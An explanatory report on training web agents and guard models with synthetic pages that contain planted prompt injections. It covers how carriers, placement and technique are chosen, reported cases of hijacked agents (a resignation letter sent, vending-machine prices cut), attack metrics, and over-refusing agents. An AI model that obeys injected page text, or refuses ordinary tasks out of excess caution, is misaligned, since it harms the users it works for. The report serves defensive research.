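# Synthetic web pages with planted prompt injections as training data for AI agents

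## What are planted injections, and why train web agents on artificial pages?

A web agent is a language model that carries out a user's task by reading web pages and clicking, typing or calling tools. Strangers write most of those pages, and some include text meant for the agent rather than human visitors. A prompt injection is text that someone places in content an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Some authors also use the term for users' attempts to override a developer's rules. In this report, it means only the indirect kind, which arrives through third-party content and is the kind web agents mostly face.

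One defence is to train the agent on artificial pages into which the developers have inserted such attacks. These inserted attacks are called planted injections.

### Two kettles and a tea towel

Suppose a user asks an agent which of two kettles to buy. The documentation for Google's *Computer use* tool lists this kind of task, gathering product information, prices and reviews from shops, among those developers can build agents to do.

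The agent works in a loop. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* describes one version, in which the model receives the user's request, a screenshot and a history of recent actions, and returns the next action, such as clicking or typing. Software performs that action in the browser and calls the model again with the new screen. For the kettles, this might take a dozen turns, in which the agent opens the first product page, notes the wattage and price, scrolls through the reviews, does the same for the second kettle, and writes the answer.

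Now an attacker posts a review of the second kettle. The attacker opens with an ordinary remark about the lid, then asks any AI assistant reading the review to put a tea towel in the basket, which the user never requested. The review is the carrier, the kind of content that holds the injection. The placement is the injection's exact spot, such as the second paragraph of the review text. The technique is how the attacker words the request to persuade the model, for instance by presenting it as a shop rule. If the attack works, the model follows the instruction "as if it had come from the user", in the words of Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.

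The attack is possible because the model receives the user's request and the reviewer's sentence in the same input. Chat formats mark the source of each part, but the marks are also input, and the model has to learn how to use them. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes training models to trust system messages most, followed by developer messages, user messages and tool output. A web page comes in as tool output, so it gets the least trust. Without that training, the order has little effect on what a model does. Early attackers could simply edit a Wikipedia article to include direct instructions to AI agents, and according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), models that had not seen hostile content in training would often comply. The basic reason for putting hostile content into the training data is to teach models not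 to follow such instructions.

A tea towel is harmless, but the same mechanism can cause serious harm. In a demonstration from OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the user asks a browser agent to draft an out-of-office reply, but the agent comes across a malicious email in the inbox and sends the user's chief executive a resignation letter. Anthropic, in its account of prompt injection and Claude Opus 4.5, gives two reasons why browsing is especially exposed: every page, embedded document and advertisement can carry an attack, and attackers can exploit an agent's ability to fill in forms, click buttons and download files in many ways. The attacker also doesn't have to choose a victim, because one review on a public page can reach every agent that shops there.

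### Why the agent cannot ignore the page

Telling the agent to disregard everything on the page isn't a workable fix, because the agent needs the wattage and price listed there. The complaint about the leaking lid may appear only in the reviews, a few lines above the mention of the tea towel. The agent also needs the page's controls, because it can't open the second kettle's page without the link.

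Ignoring only the instructions does not work either, because shop pages contain many legitimate ones, such as choosing a plug type before adding to basket or entering a postcode to see delivery dates. Willison (2024), summarising an early OpenAI paper on the instruction hierarchy, noted that some instructions in untrusted text are harmless and that refusing all of them may give users a worse experience. The paper proposed training models to judge whether a lower-ranked instruction supports the user's goal or conflicts with it. Choosing a plug type supports the purchase of a kettle, but the tea towel does not.

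Attackers can blur that line. OpenAI reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation that fraudsters use on people. Its example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email reads like a colleague's follow-up on a staffing project and mentions in passing a step that would send an employee's details elsewhere. In testing, it worked half the time when the user made one specific request. OpenAI argues that detecting such text with a filter that doesn't see the context is much the same problem as detecting a lie.

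What the agent can be fooled by also depends on its page view, the form in which it receives the page. There are four common ones:

- HTML is the page's source code, including comments and hidden form fields that no human visitor sees.
- Markdown is a simplified text version that keeps headings, links and lists.
- An accessibility tree is the structured list of text, links and buttons that a browser builds for screen readers.
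- A screenshot is a picture of the page as displayed.

An injection can appear in only one view of a page. White text on a white background, for example, is invisible in a screenshot but present in the HTML. Builders of training data differ on how much of the HTML to use. Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseSafe*, put some of their attacks in HTML comments and data attributes. *WebAgentGuard* (2026) strips tag attributes from its pages, on the grounds that web agents do not perceive them directly. Either choice can be right for a given agent, but the stripped pages cannot train a defence on attacks placed in attributes.

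### How to count a success

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker achieves their goal. The figure can differ depending on which denominator is used. In Anthropic's September 2026 system card, attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 without added safeguards succeeded in 2.64% of attempts in the browser, but at least once in 10 of the 110 test environments (9%).

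A low attack success rate is not enough, because an agent can achieve one trivially. Two more measures guard against this. Clean completion is the share of user tasks that the agent finishes correctly when the page has no injection, and attacked completion is the share it finishes correctly when the page has one. A fair comparison uses a control page, which is identical to the attacked page except that it lacks the injection. In the invented numbers below, each agent does 100 shopping tasks twice, once on the control page and once on the attacked page, and the attack success rate is calculated only from the attacked runs.

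| Agent | Clean completion | Attacked completion | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training against injections | 90% | 70% | 40% |
| Refuses every task | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stops at anything resembling an instruction | 55% | 5% | 1% |
| Ignores the injection and carries on | 89% | 86% | 2% |

The agent that refuses every task has the lowest attack success rate, zero, but it is useless. The agent in the third row has the second lowest and is nearly as useless, because it gives up on almost half of the ordinary pages, and anyone who plants an injection can stop it from finishing the shopping. Only the last agent is worth using, though its attack success rate is the highest of the three defended agents.

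The 70% and 40% in the first row add up to more than 100%, so in at least ten tasks the agent compared the kettles correctly and also bought the tea towel. A user who checked only the answer in those tasks would not notice the purchase.

Training can produce an agent that refuses too often. OpenAI calls over-refusal the classic example of a shortcut that earns high reward but is useless in practice. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which describes an automated attacker the company uses in training, notes the same problem in evaluation, where a model that does less is naturally harder to attack.

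### Training the agent and training a guard

Developers use three main methods to change how a model behaves on an attacked page.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate finished examples. One example might be the kettle page with its planted review, followed by a transcript in which the agent compares the kettles and leaves the basket unchanged. Training on this example makes the model more likely to produce that transcript.

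Preference training uses pairs of transcripts that start from the same attacked page. In one, the agent ignores the reviewer, and in the other, it fetches the tea towel. Training makes the first more likely relative to the second, so the model learns from the mistake as well as from the right answer.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the task, a program or another model scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. No one has to write the correct transcript in advance, but the method needs a page that responds to clicks and a reliable way to score what happened.

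All of these can train either the web agent or a guard model, a separate model that inspects a page and flags injections before or while the agent acts. Unlike the agent, a guard doesn't have to complete a task such as shopping. *WebAgentGuard* uses GPT-5 to write pages and the reasoning that leads to the correct verdict on each one, then trains a guard on them with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) trains the agent itself inside a web world model, a language model that replaces a working website by predicting the next page after each action.

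Tests of a guard usually include its false-positive rate, the share of harmless pages that it flags. Small rates add up over a browsing session. If a guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages, and its errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm over 50 harmless pages is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. A guard that flags everything catches every injection but has a false-positive rate of 100%, so guards can also have the refuse-everything problem.

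Published figures often combine the effects of training the model and adding safeguards around it. Anthropic's internal attacker succeeded in 1.4% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, which include classifiers that scan incoming content. It succeeded in 8.0% of attempts against the model alone, and only this figure measures the trained agent by itself.

### Why the pages are artificial

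Artificial pages are more convenient for training in several ways than real attacks collected from the live web, though developers could in principle use those too. Some of these advantages are nearly essential for reinforcement learning.

The first reason is that planted injections are already labeled. Whoever plants the tea-towel review knows which sentence is the attack and what it is meant to make the agent do, and can write a short program that checks the basket afterwards. On a real web page, someone has to find the injection, then argue about whether a given sentence is an attack or just pushy marketing.

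Developers can also reset an artificial shop. Reinforcement learning may run the same task many times, and each run should start with an empty basket and the same two prices. A real shop's stock changes, its site stores data about visitors, and its owners may object to ten thousand automated visits.

Training on live websites can also cause real damage. Training against an attack is informative only if the attack sometimes works, and when it does, the agent actually sends the letter or spends the money. In an OpenAI test, GPT-Red refined its attacks in simulation and then used them on the live agent running a vending machine in the company's office. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelled another customer's order. That damage was tolerable in a single test with a vending machine, but it would not be in repeated training of agents with access to bank accounts.

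Volume is another reason. OpenAI says human testers produce valuable attacks but cannot supply the quantity and diversity that training needs. The builder of an artificial page also controls where the attack sits. On a live shop, an agent might answer the user's question without ever scrolling down to the hostile review, and it would then learn nothing about injections from that run. Anthropic selects its browser test environments so that the model always encounters the attack, and a training set can be built the same way.

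Artificial pages differ from the live web, so an agent trained on them may learn to resist attacks only on pages that look like its training data.

### From templates to pages written by a model

Writing thousands of kettle pages by hand is impractical. Procedural generation produces them with a program that makes varied choices within set rules. The simplest such program is a code template with slots. It draws two kettle names, two prices and a handful of reviews from lists, picks one review at random, and inserts the injection there. Every label is exact because the program places the injection itself, and a control page is easy to make by running the program again with the same choices and skipping the last step. The weakness is that the pages all resemble one another.

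Zhang and colleagues build pages that are partly real and partly artificial. They take anonymised text from real websites, wrap it in HTML from templates in eight styles, and add distractors, which are harmless elements that resemble attacks. To make a malicious sample, they either put an injection in a hidden element or have a language model rewrite visible text to include an attack that fits the page's subject. They use the resulting 14,719 samples to train and test a guard model, not an agent.

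A language model can also write the whole page. *WebAgentGuard* prompts GPT-5 for pages on different topics and in different design styles. The wording and subjects vary more than they would if a program filled in a list of slots, but the designer loses some control. The model may give the same kettle two different prices, in which case even a perfect agent couldn't answer a user's question about the price.

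### What the laboratories say they do

The most direct statement comes from Anthropic, which says in its account of Claude Opus 4.5 that it uses reinforcement learning to make the model resistant to injections. It exposes Claude to injections "embedded in simulated web content" and rewards it for identifying the malicious instructions and refusing to comply, even when they sound authoritative or urgent. Anthropic lists this separately from its work on classifiers. According to its 2026 system cards, it tested Opus 5 in July on 129 browser environments and Fable 5.1 in September on 110, none of which the models had seen in training.

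OpenAI described two stages. For the Atlas browser, in December 2025, it trained an automated attacker that could test a candidate injection in a simulator, see how the target agent would react, and revise it. The company then trained the browser agent against the attacks it found and released the updated agent to users. By July 2026, the GPT-Red work had made the setup more general. OpenAI built a broad collection of scenarios, each specifying what the attacker controls (a banner on a web page, the body of an email, part of a file, or the output of a tool) and what counts as a successful attack. During the attacker's training, the defending models earned reward for resisting attacks and for completing their original task; an agent that refuses everything cannot do both. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that it continued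 to scale up the approach for that model.

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how a system called Simula expands a catalogue of known attacks into many variants. Google retrains its detectors, which are separate from Gemini, on one part of this data and validates them on another. It also uses synthetic data to harden Gemini itself, so that the model ignores embedded commands while still following the user's request. This work mainly concerns email and documents, so it applies less directly to web pages such as shops and forums.

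Three large developers say they train on planted injections, and Anthropic explicitly says it does so in simulated web pages. It is harder to tell from these accounts how much the training achieves. Anthropic's description is two sentences long. Anthropic's description, OpenAI's account of GPT-Red and Gavish's post all lack a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the artificial pages. Comparing successive models doesn't isolate the effect, because they differ in many other ways. The academic work is smaller in scale, but it does describe how the pages were made.

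## How are synthetic pages with planted injections built?

A training example for a guard model contains a user task, a page in the form the agent would receive it, and a label for whether the page has an injection. A training example for an agent contains the starting state of a working site or tool, a user task, and a program that checks the state after the agent has acted. Builders differ mainly in where they get the page, which largely determines how much the data costs, how much control they have, and how closely the result resembles the live web.

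*WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-offs between ways of building web training environments in general. Mirrors built with human help need engineering work for each site. A recording of a real site preserves its appearance, but the replay can respond only to actions the recording covers. A language model can generate a site on demand, but the result may drift from the site it should copy. Planted injections add another difficulty, because the attack must be placed where a real attacker could write and the agent will look.

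### Pages written by a language model

*WebAgentGuard* prompts GPT-5 to write a website in English with working images and to return only the HTML code. The short prompt has two blanks, one for the website's topic and one for its style. The 164 topics, in 24 categories, come from Similarweb, a company that ranks websites by traffic, and range from price comparison to bingo. GPT-5 also wrote the list of 230 styles, which includes "cozy retro kitchen" and "zombie outbreak theme". The researchers generated 20 pages per topic with random styles, for a total of 3,280 pages. These cover less than 9% of the 37,720 possible pairings of topic and style.

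The blanks are there to keep the model from repeating itself. *Weblica* (2026) used a coding agent to write whole websites, without injections, for training web agents. It found that the sites converged on a narrow range of looks and content unless the category and visual style were sampled for each one. Its training set has 2,560 sites and 44,227 tasks.

*WebAgentGuard* turned the GPT-5 pages into harmless samples. It checked a random five of the 20 pages on each topic to confirm that they were safe. It also took a screenshot of every page and reduced the HTML to its visible content. GPT-5 then wrote a user instruction to suit each page.

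For the attacked version, the researchers inserted an instruction at a random position in the HTML and took a new screenshot in which it was visible. The instructions came from Stanford Alpaca, a 2023 collection of everyday requests for teaching a language model to follow instructions. This method is easy, but it produces odd attacks. The request usually has nothing to do with the page and would do the user little harm. It may also appear where no stranger could write, such as in the shop's own heading. A guard can do well on such data by spotting out-of-place sentences, which a competent attacker tries to avoid writing.

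GPT-5 wrote the reasoning that the guard imitates. It received each page with the correct label and an instruction to reason as if it did not know the label. The researchers discarded explanations that revealed the label or reached the wrong verdict. The final dataset has 1,921 samples for supervised fine-tuning, 3,454 for reinforcement learning and 1,000 for evaluation, each split almost evenly between attacked and harmless pages.

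### Real pages with attacks laid over them

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARD*, also train a guard model, but they start from real websites. They took the 50 most visited sites in each of 21 Similarweb categories and kept 808 valid URLs after filtering. For each URL they generated five harmless user tasks (4,040 in all) and ran a browsing agent on each task for up to 100 steps. They saved the HTML and a screenshot at every step, so the recordings can include search results and half-completed forms, which a program that fetched only front pages would miss.

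Cao and colleagues then add text to the recorded page. They first choose a channel, their term for the interface element or content field that presents the text. For real pages they name seven channels, though they report eight in their statistics: footer text, alert box, badge, banner, notification, inset chat and pop-up. They also choose whether the text will appear in the HTML, the screenshot or both.

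A malicious sample also needs an attacker's goal. These goals fall into six types, including stealing user information, taking unauthorised actions and altering the agent's memory. The researchers wrote or collected 100 specific goals for each of five types. The sixth type is spoiling the user's task, so a language model derives the goal from that task.

The sampling formula puts these choices together. Let H₀ and S₀ be the recorded HTML and screenshot, I the user's instruction, g the attacker's goal, c the channel and ℓ the location. A model M, here Gemini 3 Flash, writes the text p:

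- Malicious sample: p ~ M(H₀, S₀, I, g, c, ℓ)
- Harmless sample: p ~ M(H₀, S₀, I, c, ℓ)

The symbol ~ means that p is a random draw from the model's possible outputs. In practice the model writes three candidates at different temperatures, a setting that controls how varied its output is, and the pipeline picks one at random. If c(p) is the text displayed in its channel, for example as a banner, the finished page is one of these:

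- HTML only: (H₀ + c(p), S₀)
- Screenshot only: (H₀, S₀ + c(p))
- Both: (H₀ + c(p), S₀ + c(p))

The two sampling lines differ only in g. The harmless page also gets a banner, which the same model writes for the same page but without an attacker's goal. If only attacked pages had extra banners, the guard could score perfectly by detecting banners, and it would then flag ordinary cookie notices. A control page with nothing in place of the injection would not prevent that. For the same reason, Cao and colleagues vary the look within each channel, using 193 font styles and thousands of background images.

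The resulting pages are real apart from the added text, but each is a static snapshot. That is enough for a guard, which only has to classify the page, but if an agent clicked the pop-up's close button, nothing would happen. Editing the HTML and the screenshot separately also creates some pairings that browsers rarely produce. A browser draws the screen from the HTML, so text that appears only in the screenshot is equivalent to something like text inside an image on a live site.

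### Replica platforms with attacks inside user content

A pop-up on a shop's page simulates an attack by someone who controls an advertisement or the site itself, while the kettle reviewer controls neither. Private email and messages are behind logins, so a crawl of popular URLs will mostly miss them.

Cao and colleagues therefore built 20 imitation platforms, covering email, messaging, online shopping, social media and collaborative work, with layouts and interactions modelled on real systems. They prepared 20 harmless tasks for each platform. They put the injection in a field that users or sellers fill in, such as a message, a comment, a product description or a project's readme file. The sampling formula is the same, but the text has to pass as something a person would post there. Guards trained on only one of the two kinds of page missed more of the attacks that resemble the other kind.

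The researchers divided the material by site:

| Use | Real URLs | Replica platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training (WARD-Base) | 709 | 10 |
| Later training against an adaptive attacker | 49 | 4 |
| Testing | 50 | 6 |

No site appears in two rows. A random split of individual samples would have been much weaker, because consecutive screenshots of one site can be nearly identical, and the test set would contain near-copies of the guard's training pages.

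The first row alone accounts for 177,585 samples (90,802 harmless and 86,783 malicious), about 33 times the number of training samples in *WebAgentGuard*. The samples in this row are less varied than that total suggests, because there are about 247 per site on average.

Cao and colleagues also generate explanations differently. Their model first tries to find the injection without being given the answer. An evaluator compares the model's verdict and stated location with the correct answer and, if either is wrong, returns a hint for another attempt. An explanation from a successful first attempt must come from the page, because the model has seen neither the answer nor a hint.

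### Environments written as code

Frozen pages can't show whether an agent finished the shopping, because there is no basket to inspect. *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) generates complete working environments as programs, but they are for agents that call software functions, and browsers and web pages are outside its scope. In its hotel-booking environment, an agent calls a function and gets data back without seeing a page. The method is still relevant to web agents because an online shop is also a database in which strangers can write some of the fields.

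A language model first drafts a blueprint from a sample request in an existing tool-use dataset. It infers what kind of system the request belongs to, then works out what that system must store, which rules it must enforce, and which operations it should offer. Next, a model translates the blueprint into a Python program in which each operation is a function the agent can call. One agent then calls the functions with varied inputs, and another judges the results. The environment's score is the share of calls that behave correctly, and the pipeline discards environments that score below a threshold. Mou and colleagues had 191 environments left after this stage.

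The researchers then look for fields where they can plant an injection. A usable field must hold free text, such as a comment rather than a date, and the environment must have one operation that writes to the field and another that reads it. They also run an agent on a harmless task and keep only the fields it reads. Of the 191 environments, 88 had such a field, and the researchers used 60 of these for training and 28 for testing.

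For each training environment, the researchers created five starting states, each with a user task, which gave 300 combinations. A model then devised a hijacking task for the chosen field, put it into one of six fixed templates, and appended it to the field's existing content. Six attacks per combination made 1,800 candidates. The researchers removed invalid constructions and attacks that the agent would never encounter, leaving 1,040 in the training set, which they call ToolHazard-Align.

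The process is cheap. Mou and colleagues report average costs of $0.59 per environment, $0.03 per user scenario and $0.05 per attack. Inspection accounts for nearly four-fifths of the cost of an environment. At those rates, the 140 environments they considered for training, the 300 scenarios and the 1,800 attacks would cost a little under $190, or about 18 cents per surviving sample. That total excludes any spending on environments that failed inspection.

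A working website costs more. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) gave a coding agent screenshots of real sites and had it write copies with working databases. The agent then clicked through each copy to find and fix bugs. The average site took 83.5 minutes and $3.60, including task generation, so all 149 sites cost about $540. Xie and colleagues automate the reconstruction from a real URL, have a separate verifier check the result, and report 244 sites with 12,984 accepted tasks. Neither project plants injections, but the review database of a copied shop would be an obvious place for one. *AdvSim2Real* avoids building a site by using a web world model.

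| Source of the page | Main expense | What the builder controls | Likeness to the live web |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 writes it (*WebAgentGuard*) | Model calls for page, task and explanation | Topic, style, label | Invented page, often with an unrelated attack |
| Recorded real page (Cao and colleagues) | Up to 100 agent steps per task | Channel, goal, location | Real page, but frozen and with pasted text |
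| Replica platform (Cao and colleagues) | Building each platform | The whole platform and its user content | Realistic carriers on imitation sites |
| Generated tool environment (Mou and colleagues) | Automated inspection | Entire state, reset, outcome checks | No web pages |
| Coded copy of a site (Chae and colleagues) | $3.60 and 83.5 minutes per site | Entire state, reset, outcome checks | Working imitation, without injections |

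Recorded pages plus replica platforms look like the best return for the effort when training a guard, because they combine real layouts with believable carriers. Reinforcement learning for a web agent needs something closer to the coded copy, and building that takes much more checking.

### Can the agent finish the task, and will it see the attack?

Generated websites often look fine but don't work. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) examined 500 injection-free sites as a language model first produced them and found an average of 12.4 defects per site. Only 48.6% of the tasks could be completed.

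They sort the defects into four kinds. In the kettle shop, a structural defect would be a dead link to the second product, and a semantic one would be placeholder text where the wattage should be. A consistency defect would be the same kettle priced at £34 on one page and £39 on another. A feasibility defect would be a missing "add to basket" button when the task is to buy something. Structural and semantic defects were the most common, but feasibility defects were the most likely to block a task.

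Simple rules, such as testing every link, took half a minute per site but raised the share of feasible tasks to only 53.2%. A single GPT-4 checker reached 70.4% in 12 minutes. The full method of Zhang, Cheng and colleagues combines rules with several specialised checkers, repairs only the faulty parts and checks again. It reached 94.8% in 18 minutes.

Such faults do little harm to a guard's training data, since the guard never clicks anything, but they matter a great deal in reinforcement learning. An agent that ignores the injection and then hits a dead link gets no reward for completing the task, although it did nothing wrong.

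A program can confirm that a task is possible by solving it. Chae and colleagues have a language model write each task together with a short program that queries the site's database. In their example, the task is to find the cheapest apartment listed in Columbus, Ohio. If the program returns a listing, that listing becomes the answer key. Human reviewers of a small sample found 90% of the tasks doable but only 76% of the automatic judges correct. The most common cause of incorrect judges was a reset that refilled the database with different random data, which left the answer key out of date. Running the program again fixes this.

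A database query can confirm that the cheapest apartment exists even if the page lacks a working sort button. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues use a stricter test, counting a task as feasible only if some limited sequence of actions on the site completes it.

Adding the attack can break a working task, for example by covering a price the agent needs. Mou and colleagues reduce this risk by appending the attack to a field's original text. When OpenAI converts existing agent tasks into training environments for GPT-Red, it requires any image that replaces original content to include the facts needed to answer the user.

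In the adaptive stage of their training, Cao and colleagues check each attack with a validator, a language model that receives the user's task, the attacker's goal, the inserted text, the processed HTML and the screenshot. It checks whether the text serves the goal and appears in the HTML and the screenshot as the record requires. It also rates from 1 to 4 how likely the text is to redirect an agent, where 3 means plausibly strong enough. It typically rejects text that is too weak, merely informative, unrelated to the goal or missing from the page view where it should appear. WARD-Base has a looser safeguard. Its pipeline accepts a model's explanation only after the model has identified the injection.

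Text can be present on a page that the agent never reads. The most direct test, used by Mou and colleagues, is to run an agent on the harmless task and see what it opens. Their human reviewers later examined 92 candidate test tasks and found more than 99% solvable. The outcome checks agreed with human judgement over 95% of the time. Those figures are better than those for copied websites, perhaps partly because a tool environment has no buttons that could be misplaced.

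### One kettle page from parameters to record

In an invented example, the builder draws the topic "price comparison" and the style "cozy retro kitchen". The injection will appear in a customer review and tell the agent to add a tea towel to the basket, claiming that this is a shop rule.

The builder sets the facts before creating any pages. In an example shop, kettle A has 2,200 watts and costs £34. Kettle B has 3,000 watts and costs £41, and one reviewer reports a leaking lid. The shop also stocks a tea towel because the attack requires one. Without it, the attack success rate would be zero even if the agent obeyed the injection. A language model writes the page design, and a program fills in the prices from the database so that they match on every page.

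The next step is to write the user's task, in which the agent must name the most powerful kettle under £45 that doesn't leak. The correct answer is A, but an agent that looks only at the specifications will choose B. The task therefore gives the agent a reason to open the reviews, where the injection will be.

A model now uses the page, the task and the goal to write the malicious review, and it also writes an ordinary review for the harmless version. The program adds the malicious review below the existing complaint about the lid, because overwriting that complaint would remove the page's only evidence of a leak and make B the right answer.

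The first check fails. The record requires the injection in both the HTML and the screenshot, but the screenshot shows only the top of the page and the reviews are further down. The builder scrolls to the reviews, takes another screenshot and repeats the check. A test agent then completes the task on the harmless version and opens the reviews on its way. The finished record looks like this:

| Field | Content |
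|---|---|
| User task | Name the most powerful kettle under £45 that doesn't leak |
| Correct answer | Kettle A |
| Carrier and placement | Review of kettle B, second paragraph |
| Technique | Request presented as a shop rule |
| Attacker's goal | Tea towel in the basket |
| Page views | Processed HTML; screenshot at the reviews |
| Label and location | Malicious; HTML and screenshot |
| Task check | The final answer names kettle A |
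| Attack check | The basket contains a tea towel |
| Starting state | Empty basket, saved database |

A guard trains on the task, the two page views, the label and the location. An agent gets the task and the live shop, without access to the two checks that run after it finishes.

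## Why should varying the pages at random help, and what does robotics show?

The kettle page got its topic and style by random draws from two lists. The reason for making thousands of such draws comes from robotics. Robots learn cheaply and safely in a simulator, but no simulator matches the world exactly, and a robot can come to depend on details that exist only in the simulation. Domain randomization varies the simulated conditions at random during training, so widely that the real world looks like one more variation. A web agent trained on a single shop template can similarly come to depend on details of that template.

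### A detector trained on implausible tables

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a model to output the coordinates of a particular object, such as a cone or a cube, from one camera picture of a table. Every training picture came from a simulator with crude graphics. For each picture, a program randomly chose new positions for the objects, the camera and the lights, and added zero to ten distractor objects. It covered each surface with a random colour, a gradient or a checker pattern, so most of the scenes didn't look like a real room.

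The researchers then tested the detectors on 480 real webcam pictures. The average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. That was accurate enough for a real robot arm to pick up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts, some on very cluttered tables.

Some kinds of variation mattered much more than others. Training without distractors raised the error on cluttered real tables from 1.8 cm to 7.2 cm, but only from 1.3 cm to 1.5 cm when the object was alone on the table. Testing only on uncluttered tables would have hidden the weakness almost entirely. Fixing the camera position reduced accuracy modestly, and leaving out random image noise made hardly any difference. Accuracy fell sharply when the training set had fewer than 1,000 different textures.

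The method can be written as an average. Let θ be the model's weights and λ the list of environment parameters, such as colours and camera angle. P is the distribution from which the program draws λ, and L(θ, λ) is the loss, a number that is higher when the model does worse in that environment. Training then looks for the weights with the lowest expected loss:

- minimise over θ: E[L(θ, λ)], where λ ~ P

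A detector that relies on the cone being red does badly on most draws, so its average loss is high, while one that relies on shape does well on nearly all of them. Tobin and colleagues randomized colour, which made it useless as a clue, and left each object's shape and size unchanged. However, the formula covers only the environments that P can produce, so it doesn't guarantee good performance on a real scene outside that range.

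### Widening the ranges as the robot improves

Someone has to choose the ranges. At OpenAI, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated that choice. Their method, automatic domain randomization, works as follows:

1. Training starts in a single simulated environment, with measured values for friction, cube size and so on.
2. Now and then the program sets one parameter to the end of its current range, draws the others at random, and records how well the robot does.
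3. After enough trials at that end, it compares the average score with two thresholds. A high score moves the end outwards by a fixed step, and a low one moves it back.
4. In the meantime, the robot trains on random draws from the current ranges.

By the end of training, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, although the real hand would operate only at 9.8.

The researchers compared hand-picked and automatic ranges on a simpler task, in which the hand turns a block to one requested orientation after another. The table gives the average number of successes in a row, capped at 50.

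| Ranges used in training | In simulation | On the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, longest run | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The real-hand figures come from only ten trials each, but the gaps are large. In simulation, the first two rows are nearly equal. The hand-picked ranges were also out of date, because the team had chosen them for an earlier version of the hardware and simulator. A policy (the trained controller) from that earlier project had once averaged 18.8 successes but achieved 4.0 on the new set-up. Website redesigns could make training pages out of date in the same way.

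On the Rubik's Cube itself, the best policy completed a full scramble, which is as hard as solving the cube, in two of ten trials and got at least halfway in six. The policy with hand-picked ranges never got halfway. The best policy took months to train, and the whole project used about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

The system that located the cube by camera shows most clearly why testing in simulation can mislead. Without randomization, it misjudged the cube's orientation by 4° in simulation and by 129° in reality. With randomization, the errors were 6.5° and 7.8°. Before any test with real cameras, the randomized model would have looked like the worse of the two. For the same reason, a low attack success rate on pages from the training generator is poor evidence that an agent will resist attacks on the live web.

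Akkaya and colleagues suggest that wide variation also teaches a policy to adapt. A network can't memorise a separate solution for every environment, so one with a memory may learn to identify the environment it is in. Over the course of a simulated trial, their policy became about 1.6 seconds faster at flipping the cube, and it slowed down again when they wiped its memory. A web agent might likewise learn to identify which blocks of an unfamiliar site are open to strangers, but this is a guess.

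### From friction to fonts

For a web page, λ is a list of design and content choices. The agent may learn a shortcut from any choice the builder leaves fixed.

| Parameter | Possible variation | Shortcut if it stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Reviews below the product, beside it or in a tab | Ignore one region of the page |
| Fonts and colours | Text size, contrast, dark mode | Distrust one style of box |
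| Site type | Shop, forum, inbox, calendar | Resist injections only while shopping |
| Language | English, Polish, both on one page | Resist injections only in English |
| Length | Three reviews or three hundred | Look for attacks only near the top |
| Placement | First review, last review, pop-up | Check one spot and trust the rest |
| Wording | Polite, urgent, official | React to a stock phrase |
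| Timing | On loading, after a click, at checkout | Stop checking after the first page |

Who wrote a piece of text and whether following it serves the user's task must both stay informative, as shape did for the detector. "Choose a plug type" in the shop's own order form helps the user buy a kettle, but a customer's request to add a tea towel does not, whatever its font.

This limits how freely a builder can shuffle the page. Reviews can move around, but they should still look like reviews, with a customer's name or a star rating that separates them from the shop's own text. If a program put sentences into random elements regardless of who wrote them, the agent couldn't tell the authors apart and could at best learn to distrust everything. The injection itself may contain a false claim about its author, since real attackers make such claims too. A review worded as a shop rule is a good training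 example because the page around it shows that a customer wrote it.

The builder has to sample every parameter except the attack itself from the same distribution for attacked and harmless pages, as with the banners added to recorded pages. Otherwise, something like the number of reviews will reveal which pages contain an attack.

### Ranges that miss and ranges that are too wide

Varying one parameter widely does not make up for leaving another fixed. If every training injection is on the page from the start, an agent trained on a thousand colour schemes still learns nothing about text that appears only at checkout. Wording is harder to randomize. Tobin and colleagues could use meaningless checker patterns on tables because the detector only had to ignore them. Random words will never produce a plausible email from a colleague, so a person or a model has to write the attacks, and their variety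 is limited to what that writer comes up with.

Ranges can also be too wide to learn from. Akkaya and colleagues trained policies from scratch on fixed ranges of four widths, and training took longer on wider ranges. They suspect that a hard enough task with wide enough ranges would be impossible to learn, because the robot would almost never succeed and so get no useful reward. A web agent could get stuck the same way if its first training sites were all long, cluttered and in several languages.

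Automatic widening would carry over easily to anything countable. Suppose the number of reviews runs from 5 to 20. The builder tests the agent on shops with exactly 20 reviews and draws everything else at random. If the agent finishes the task and leaves the tea towel alone in at least 90% of runs, the limit rises to 25. If it does so in fewer than 60%, the limit drops to 15. Site types and techniques have no such scale, so a builder can add them one at a time but has to decide the order some other way.

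### Physics does not choose the worst case

The analogy with robotics is imperfect mainly because an attacker can choose the prompt injections that an agent handles worst. Nobody picks the friction in a robot's joints to make the robot fail, so its average performance over realistic training ranges is a reasonable forecast of how it will perform in use.

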